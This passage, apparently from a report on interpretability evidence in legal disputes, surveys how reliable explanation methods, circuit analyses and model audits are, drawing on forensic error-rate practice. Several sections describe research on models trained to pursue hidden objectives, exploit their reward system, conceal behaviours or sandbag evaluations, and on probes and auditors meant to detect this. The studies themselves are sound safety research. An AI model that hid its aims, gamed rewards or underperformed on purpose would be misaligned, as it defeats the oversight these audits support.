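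Miller and colleagues re-examined an earlier test of three search algorithms on two tiny networks built to run known programs. The algorithms had failed to recover the correct circuits in full. But the earlier researchers had defined those circuits by setting activations to zero, while the algorithms swapped activations between inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. They also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that each used a different procedure, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

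### Autoencoder features from different seeds

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed. Each feature has two directions, one that detects a pattern and one that rebuilds the activations from it. For each direction, they paired the features of one autoencoder with those of another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that partner in both directions.

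By this definition, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Smaller ones, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent. Even across nine Pythia autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in an average one had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features still had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its closest partner in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words.

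The overlap was greater with longer training and smaller with larger autoencoders. The method of matching made little difference. Most of these experiments used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active at a time. ReLU autoencoders, an older type, had more overlap, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders had found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the pessimism that such results have encouraged. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. This figure is the average similarity between matched features, not the share of features that recur. They tried several settings for each type of autoencoder and kept the most consistent one, so less careful analysts may get lower scores. Consistency depended strongly on how often a feature was active, averaging 0.51 for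 the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. This is a problem for legal uses because the feature in dispute may well be rare.

A much larger experiment partly supports both sides. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They matched features by a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose did, comparing only the rebuilding directions and letting several features match the same partner. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly every run and about 10 per cent in almost none. With ten times as much training data, 8 per cent of features were still unstable.

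Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the experimenters removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activations in every run. Two runs can describe the same region with different features without either being wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data but do not claim that it explains every unstable feature.

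The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is more consistent across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU is, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, although ReLU reproduced the activations less accurately in the latter's tests. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, but their ReLU autoencoders contained many features that were hardly ever active, which lowered the average consistency score. The choice of measure may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

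Repeating the training also reveals a problem that label scores don't show. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues saw good label scores, as Heap and colleagues had on other random networks, but the stable features largely disappeared. If the bank's analyst relies on a feature labelled "missed payments", it is worth training several more autoencoders and reporting how many contain that feature. This takes little compute compared with training the bank's model.

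### Labels that change with the text

A neuron's label may fit only one kind of text, and repeating the analysis with a new random seed will not reveal this. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, its top sentences showed characters taking documents, cards or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. An analyst who had only one of these collections would have found a clear and apparently well-supported label.

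The researchers repeated this for 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. Two annotators also judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had been chosen. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82 per cent of those that most activated a random combination of neurons, and 14 per cent of those drawn at random. The patterns were real, but they were not evidence that the neuron had a special meaning. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction have something in common. The patterns differ between collections because each collection occupies its own region.

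Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every label on several datasets. A single diverse dataset may also help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a mixture of many smaller collections for this reason, but acknowledges that a neuron's strongest examples could still all come from one of them. If the bank's labels are based on ordinary web text, they need to be tested on loan files.

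### When attribution methods disagree

An analyst who runs several attribution methods on the same decision will often get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one method and against the denial according to another.

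The interviewees cared most about the top factors, their order and their direction, so the researchers built measures around these. Feature agreement is the fraction of top factors that two explanations share. Rank agreement counts only the shared factors that have the same position in both. With the original reference applicant, the refused applicant's two main factors were delinquency and inquiries, in that order. With the other reference applicant, they were short credit history and delinquency. Feature agreement is therefore 1/2, and rank agreement is 0 because delinquency moves from first place to second.

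Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about reoffending, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Disagreement tended to be stronger for the loan applicants than for reoffending, perhaps because the loan data had 20 factors instead of 7. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP scored patches and had a rank correlation of about 0.90, while two gradient-based methods scored pixels and had almost no correlation (0.001).

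On the reoffending data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with a smoothed version of itself, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This suggests that the methods disagree partly because they measure different things, as the three calculations for the bankruptcy and the fraud alert did.

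When explanations conflict, people rarely choose between them by working out which question they need to answer. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Choosing explanations this way is a weak basis for testimony, even when nobody picks the method to win a case.

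*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different interpretability methods agree about them. This may make future models easier to work with, but it cannot explain a decision an existing model has already made.

### Retraining the model as well

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two chest X-ray datasets, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. To test what they call repeatability, they trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two maps for each X-ray. To test reproducibility, they compared maps from two different kinds of network. Their similarity score was 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no common structure.

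| Test | Pneumothorax: worst and best method | Pneumonia: worst and best method |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of network, trained twice | 0.18 and 0.64 | 0.27 and 0.84 |
| Two kinds of network | 0.17 and 0.49 | 0.18 and 0.75 |

For comparison, the researchers trained networks to mark the abnormal area. The areas marked by two such networks had a similarity of 0.98 for pneumothorax and 0.80 for pneumonia.

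These tests changed the network as well as the seed, so they do not show that the saliency methods were wrong. Two networks can base the same diagnosis on different parts of an X-ray, and faithful maps would then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match. Their figures matter when a doctor uses a map to find the disease, because a collapsed lung is in the same place whichever network is used. In a lawsuit about one network, an expert should keep the network fixed and vary only the explanation method's own seed and settings.

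XRAI, the method with the best scores in the table, failed the randomisation test because its maps stayed too similar to the originals when the network had random weights. Another comparison used a single fixed map, the average of the abnormal areas in other patients' X-rays. This map is perfectly repeatable, like the method that always returns "income", and it marked the collapsed lung as well as or better than most of the saliency methods.

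### When variation is harmless

In the small "or" network, units A and B each copy the same input, so one analysis may return the circuit with only A and the next the circuit with only B. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, meaning they don't overlap. Because the units are interchangeable, this difference doesn't affect a claim that the input reaches the output, but it rules out a claim that A alone was responsible.

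Circuits may also share a core and differ only in edges that contribute little. The Jaccard index would exaggerate this difference because it counts every edge equally. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. Similarly, different autoencoder features may describe the same region of the activations. In one experiment with artificial data, Song and colleagues gave autoencoders twice as many features as the data contained. The learned features matched true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because different runs could learn different good features.

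Analysts can too easily dismiss every difference as harmless after seeing it, though. They can avoid this by writing down the claim before repeating the analysis and then counting how often it holds. Suppose 100 bootstrap samples of the bank's data give 60 circuits that pass through component A and 40 that pass through component B. If all 100 circuits carry the delinquency record to the score, the claim that delinquency affects the score through the network holds in every sample, but the claim that A carries it holds in only 60. If A also encodes income and B does not, the analyst cannot treat the two groups of circuits as equivalent in a dispute about income. The next step is to intervene on both components in the same applications and test whether the score depends on either or both.

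### Many analysts and one dataset

In each of these experiments, a single research group chose the variations, and it may have overlooked options that others would consider normal. The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study instead let independent groups choose, giving 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had performed a task about decisions under risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* notes that the teams' answers varied, and that this result inspired similar projects with recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

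*Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports that the choice of analysis changed the findings even in a simulated dataset with fewer analysis options than a real study would offer, so complicated human data are not the only cause of the variation. Some of the variation may be avoidable, since Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, trace part of it to common pitfalls and suggest ways to avoid them.

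The same design would suit interpretability. Several teams could receive the bank's model, the same applications and a precise question, such as whether raising this applicant's income by 10,000, and changing nothing else, would alter the decision. Each team would submit its answer before seeing the others'. Anyone can check the answers to that question by changing the income and running the model again. There is no such simple check for whether the model infers the applicant's sex and uses it, so disagreement between the teams would be informative in that case.

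When teams disagree, their split sets a minimum error rate. If 50 of 70 teams answer no and 20 answer yes to a question with one correct answer, at least 20 teams are wrong, which is about 29 per cent. If the majority is wrong, the error rate is 71 per cent. If all 70 agree, the minimum is zero, but they may all have used the same faulty method, and another 70 teams with the same training would not expose the mistake. Someone would have to test the teams on a model for which the correct answer is already known.

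## Tests in which the right answer was planted

Forensic scientists faced the same problem with fingerprints. An examiner compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a clean print from a suspect and judges by eye whether the same finger made both. The US Department of Justice long called the technique infallible, and a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was one in 11 million cases. Casework could not support or refute that figure, because nobody knows for certain who left a print at a real crime scene.

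In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) explained how to measure a forensic method's error rate. For methods that depend on human judgement, such as fingerprint comparison, it called for "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners many pairs of prints whose sources the researchers know, and count the mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of pairs from different fingers that examiners declare a match, and the sensitivity is the share of pairs from the same finger that they declare a match. PCAST held that these measurements should come from more than one study and that training and experience cannot replace them.

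Fingerprint analysis had two suitable studies by then. In the 2011 FBI study, 169 examiners worked on 744 pairs of prints. They wrongly declared a match about once in 600 chances, according to *pcast recommends more forensic science* (2016), and wrongly ruled one out for 7.5 per cent of the pairs that came from the same finger. PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, because the main concern is understating the false positive rate. The Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* gives these upper limits as 1 in 306 for the FBI study and 1 in 18 for a study by another crime laboratory. Mock jurors in an online experiment had guessed a rate of 1 in 5.5 million.

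### Small samples and undecided answers

A short run without mistakes is weak evidence. Suppose an analyst tries an interpretability method on 30 models that ignore income, and the method never names income. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^30. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

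A method that wrongly names income for almost one such model in ten would therefore still pass the test without a mistake one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper bound on the error rate, here 10 per cent. The analyst would need 299 trials without an error to lower the bound to 1 per cent.

PCAST applied this reasoning to an older British study in which 130 experts examined one pair of prints from different fingers and none declared a match. The upper bound on the false-match rate would be 1 in 44 if all 130 reached a conclusion, and 1 in 22 if half of them answered "inconclusive". The published paper did not separate the experts who ruled out a match from those who could not decide, so readers cannot tell which bound applies.

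How to count inconclusive answers is disputed. If examiners see 100 pairs of prints from different fingers and report 2 matches, 38 exclusions and 60 inconclusive results, the false positive rate is 2 per cent of all pairs, or 5 per cent of the 40 conclusive answers. PCAST prefers the second figure because fingerprint evidence against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive examination. The argument for the first is that an inconclusive answer does not incriminate anyone. A stricter view counts an inconclusive answer as an error when the print was good enough to decide, since examiners who know they are being tested can avoid mistakes by passing on hard pairs. The choice matters less if examiners are equally cautious in real cases, but a study of known pairs cannot establish that. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate any of these rates, and the same applies to interpretability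 methods that can answer "cannot tell".

Benjamin Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, objects that accredited laboratories have procedures for catching an individual examiner's errors, and that the error rate in practice should be lower than in the studies, which did not allow such checks. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) doubts that a second examiner's agreement can establish a method's validity, because it mostly shows that the result is repeatable. A second examiner may well catch some mistakes, but only a study that includes this step can measure how many. Kaminar also argues that the studies measured individual analysts, not the method. That may make them more useful to a court, which hears from a particular analyst using a method. Attributions and circuits also depend on the analyst's choices.

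A test's design can also make a method look better than it is. In some firearms studies, the gun that had fired each bullet was always among the candidates, so examiners could work by elimination. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) found that such studies understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold.

### Networks with a known circuit or rule

For circuits, the closest equivalent to a pair of fingerprints from a known finger is a network with a mechanism that somebody installed. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, so the designer knows what each component does. Shi and colleagues and Miller and colleagues got their good results for built-in circuits on such networks, but compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. The test networks in InterpBench are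 closer to ordinary models because they are trained to carry out a known program in chosen components. The MIB benchmark also includes ordinary language models. Nobody knows the right circuit in those, so the benchmark scores how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. This measures faithfulness, not an error rate.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted decision rules instead of circuits, in a setting much like the bank's. They trained 720 copies of a language model with two billion parameters to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Each copy followed its own rule, which used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false rule based on other fields, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. For each copy, an AI auditor saw ten decisions,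 with or without the output of one interpretability method, and predicted the copy's other decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
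| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, like the plain gradient, scores each field by tracing the output back through the network. It was the most useful method except when the model stated its true rule, when reading the statement worked better. The autoencoder and the circuit tracer did not reliably help, although both use the model's internals.

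Predicting decisions also requires knowing a rule's exact thresholds, so Zhong and colleagues separately scored whether the auditor named the right fields. A score of 100 means it named all of them and no others. Relevance patching raised the average from 61.6 to 78.4 for models with no training in explanation. In a dispute about whether income played a part, this score matters more than the accuracy of the predictions. Even with relevance patching, the auditor made many mistakes, although the rules used at most four fields and each field had a label.

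### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and co-authors (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). That is a hit rate of 75 per cent, but with only four teams the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often auditors would find other hidden objectives.

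Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including flattery, invented citations and a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then used one of two further kinds of training to discourage the model from confessing, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator questioned a model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, and there were 16 runs for each model and tool.

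The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts, without examining the model's internals. The most successful of these asked the model to continue raw text and raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents and had the weaker anti-confession training. They made the results slightly worse on models with the stronger anti-confession training. One tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because models admitted to faults they did not have.

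A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case, where a model was sceptical of AI regulation when a user discussed specific laws. The investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs on its own and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. An activation oracle, a verbaliser that answers questions about another model's activations, raised the figure to 14, and two of the prompt-writing tools raised it to 15. An expert who reported only the improvement from 1 to 8 would leave out that asking better questions helped more than the autoencoder did.

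### Alarms on models with nothing planted

Every AuditBench model has something planted in it, just as every closed set of guns contained the right one. A run can count as successful even if it includes nine wrong guesses. The benchmark therefore measures sensitivity but not the false positive rate. Measuring that rate requires ordinary trained models with nothing planted in them.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of an AI auditor on an ordinary Llama model with no hidden behaviour. The auditor read 50 of the model's answers and either described a hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. When the model had simply been asked about itself, the auditor raised a false alarm in 92 per cent of trials, typically saying that the model was secretly trying to keep users engaged. With two other prompts to the model, the false alarm rate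 fell to 51 and 47 per cent. The auditor's instructions mentioned a hidden behaviour, which may have encouraged it to find one.

Human auditors have made the same mistake. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which hid their abilities in tests. The other three were honest, but an opposing team had given some of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two deceptive ones, so they were right about only one of the five. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they were right about two. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate an error rate. The models were also designed to deceive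 the auditors. Still, the game shows that a team with ample time and access to the models' internals can misjudge most of the models it examines.

### Lie detectors and rare lies

Probes can be trained to flag deceptive answers from a model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, set the threshold of such a probe so that it flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. It then caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests. An expert could fairly call these rates excellent, but a court would also need to know how common deception is to work out how likely a flagged answer is to be deceptive.

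Suppose the probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are correct. If one answer in ten were deceptive, 91 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be correct. When only one in 1,000 is deceptive, a device that never raised an alarm would classify more answers correctly than the probe.

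Uncertainty about the false positive rate makes this worse. If the developers had tested the probe on only 30 honest answers and seen no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. At that rate, the probe would flag about 9,490 honest answers, and 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If a second detector had the original error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 per cent of the answers that both flagged would be deceptive. But two probes that read the same activations probably share many false alarms.

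FBI examiners compared hairs from actual cases under the microscope and judged some pairs to be indistinguishable. DNA tests later showed that 11 per cent of these pairs came from different people. This share of wrong positive findings depends on the proportion of suspects who were the true source as well as on the examiners' skill, so it cannot be applied to cases where that proportion differs.

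A false positive rate measured on ordinary chat may also understate how often a probe flags other honest answers. In the sandbagging game, a probe correctly flagged one of the models that hid their abilities as deceptive, but it also flagged honest models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. An opposing expert should ask which honest answers the developers used to set the threshold.

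Reliable examples of deception are harder to obtain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false answer may be a mistake, and a model instructed to lie may be playing a role. To call an answer deceptive in the ordinary sense, a researcher has to know that the model internally represented the truth and aimed to mislead, which is largely what the detector is supposed to find out. Researchers can get clean labels by instructing models to lie, but the sensitivity they measure then applies to instructed lies. The base-rate calculation is also missing a figure, because nobody knows how often models deceive without instructions.

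### Hints slipped into a prompt

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These results show that fluent reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer, though both models are old and the rates may not apply to current ones.

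The same design can measure false positives, cases where a model reports that a hint changed its answer when it did not. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used questions where the hint agreed with the answer the model gives without it, and asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. The correct reply is no, but the model may still have used the hint. As with the bankruptcy and the fraud alert, the hint and the model's own knowledge may each have been enough to produce the answer.

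Hint tests cover only one kind of cause. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions. A comparable test for the bank would add a line such as "the branch manager recommends refusal" to some applications and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. Passing would show that the model reports conspicuous recommendations, but the model might still omit an applicant's occupation or postcode, which influence a decision less openly.

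### Whether the rates carry over

PCAST's addendum states that a test establishes a method's reliability only within bounds set by the problems it includes. For planted behaviours, those bounds turn out to be narrow. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that the resulting models displayed it about equally often. If the error rate depended only on the interpretability method, it should have been similar for all of these models.

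How often an activation oracle identified a planted behaviour varied widely with the method used to train it into the model. The oracle succeeded in 41.1 per cent of attempts on average when researchers trained models directly, and in 16.3 per cent when they trained a fresh model to imitate the answers of one of those models. The average was 10.8 per cent when they worked the behaviour into the preference data that the model's developers had used in its original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one behaviour to another. Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

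*How to train your model organism* (2026) found similar variation in clinical models with planted biases. Auditors recovered racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. When they worked without internal tools, their success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model stated its bias. A hit rate from such a test may partly measure this readiness, so it may not apply to the bank's model, which may output only a score.

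The most direct evidence on whether findings from planted tests carry over to ordinary models comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who looked for unplanned behaviours in such models and then found causes for them by experiment. For example, the language model Gemma misread a short function called with the numbers 10 and 2, saying that the result would lie between 2 and 9 when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". A second AI then had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. The researchers counted a change as effective if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the shift was at most 15 points.

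Karvonen and colleagues gave this predictor one of three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a system that describes activations in sentences. For both of the main models studied, the predictor did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after an AI had spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The sentence descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the effective changes.

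They suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training leaves a trace that looks out of place. If a model that hides a secret word has that word active in an unrelated conversation, an auditor only has to notice something odd. In a natural case, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name or a missed payment, which doesn't stand out. The experiment did not test circuit methods or other tools that intervene on the model, because using them could have come close to running the very experiment whose result the AI had to predict. It is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to find causes, but it doesn't show whether copying activations between runs would work better.

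Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in planted tests are still informative, because a method that cannot recover a simple rule with labelled fields is unlikely to recover a messier one. This is persuasive if planted cases are easier than natural ones, as evidence from Karvonen and colleagues suggests. But some planted cases are probably harder. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it in writing, whereas a model that chose to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. A hit rate from planted cases can therefore overstate or understate how well a method works on the bank's model, and an expert who quotes one has to explain why the planted cases resemble the case in dispute.

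### What a blind study with fixed rules would add

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) comes closest to a forensic black-box study. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one flaw each: a group of patients whose risk the model understated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an arbitrary jump in risk at some value. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only submit invented patients and see the predictions, and it did not know which models had flaws. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its reports before the first audit, and a program applied them.

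GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Its three audits of the same model always agreed, so the repeats added no information about other models. Liu and Yang correct for this by dividing the number of audits, n, by a factor that depends on the audits per model, m, and the correlation between them, ρ:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 72 / (1 + 2 × 1) = 24

The hit rate of 96 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent, which is wider than 72 independent audits would give. The only flaw missed was the smallest of the reversed effects.

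The audits also produced many other reports. Of the 1,089 that the program could check, 60 per cent failed, whereas Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10 per cent. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but smaller than the rules required, such as a slight step in a curve, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that the program could not find at all. In 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem, although its instructions allowed an empty list. Because the rules were already fixed, Liu and Yang had to report the 60 per cent and present the milder reading as an interpretation made after seeing the results. If they had chosen the threshold at that point, they could have published a much lower figure without stating anything false.

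Blinding needs checking too. Before the first audit, Liu and Yang found that error messages from their tool revealed the layer of code that added the flaws, and they removed it. Afterwards they logged every query and looked for attempts to inspect the tool.

The analyst's instructions also affect what the hit rate means. GPT-6 Astra was told which three kinds of problem to look for, so its success does not show what it would find without that help. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the same three kinds of problem found all 24 flaws. AuditBench allowed ten guesses, and the auditor of the ordinary Llama model had to consider whether there was a hidden behaviour. An error rate reported without the analyst's instructions is as hard to interpret as a fingerprint study that does not say whether examiners could answer "inconclusive".

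A study for the bank's dispute could use the bank's own type of model and records. Researchers would train about 600 models, half of them on data in which they had shuffled the income figures among applicants. Income would not help those models predict, but they could still use details that normally go with it, such as occupation. To confirm which models used income, the researchers would change the income on test applications and run each model again. They would vary the training method, since Szablewski and colleagues found that it matters so much, and give the models to several independent analysts who did not know how many used income. Before anyone saw a model, the researchers would file the instructions and scoring rules in a public register. The instructions would state the exact question, the time allowed and whether "cannot tell" was a permitted answer.

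If a method never wrongly named income across 300 models that ignore it, its false positive rate would be at most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That bound would apply to models trained in these ways, and the two sides could still argue about how closely the bank's model resembles them. To narrow that argument, the researchers could add natural cases like those of Karvonen and colleagues, in which changing the input has already revealed the cause, and report the error rate for them separately. They could also restrict some analysts to querying the models. If those analysts did as well as the ones with an interpretability method, the expert would not need to use the method in court.

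## What adversarial tests can and cannot show about an explanation

An adversarial test is a deliberate search for a failure, whereas the repeated analyses above varied the data and settings without trying to break anything. An expert could attack the explanation of the applicant's refusal in three ways. She could make a small change to the application that leaves the score the same and check whether the explanation changes. She could look for an application for which the explanation leads to a wrong prediction. Or she could change the method's settings, as when a different reference applicant moved short credit history to the top of the list. Only the second attack can show directly that the explanation is false. The other two can show that it depends on details of the application or on the settings, but not whether it should.

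### Small changes to the input

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) proposed a measure of how easily an explanation changes, often called local sensitivity. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) writes it in this form:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ within a distance ε of x

Here φ(x) is the list of attribution scores for the input x, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. L is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input.

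A simple lender could rate missed payments and utilisation from 0 to 1 and use the higher rating as the risk score. The explanation is the plain gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each rating. An applicant with 0.60 for missed payments and 0.58 for utilisation has a score of 0.60 and the explanation (1, 0), because only missed payments affect the score. A second applicant with the ratings swapped has the same score and the explanation (0, 1). The explanations are 1.414 apart and the inputs are 0.0283 apart, a ratio of 50. The ratio approaches 100 if the second applicant's ratings are instead both very close to 0.59, with utilisation slightly higher, and no other neighbour gives a higher ratio. If the lender added the ratings instead, everyone's explanation would be (1, 1) and the local sensitivity would be 0.

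For a real model, an analyst can try only some of the neighbouring inputs, so the measured figure may be too low. The figure also depends on the units of the inputs, so a value of 50 means little without a comparison on the same scale.

The first well-known attacks of this kind were on image classifiers. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They altered each photograph in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to move the saliency map further from the original, and kept the version whose map had changed most without changing the label. No pixel's value changed by more than 8 levels on the usual scale of 256, which is hard to see. One attack moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it. After random noise of this size, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important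 pixels were still in the top 1,000, and the deliberate attacks changed the maps much more. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the false explanation in advance. They adjusted the altered picture x′ to make this sum as small as possible:

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

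The first term pulls the explanation h towards the target, the second keeps the network's output g close to its original value, and γ sets their relative weight. They did this for 100 pictures with each of six methods. The saliency map for a photograph of a dog became that of a cat, and the map for another picture spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The network's label for every picture stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

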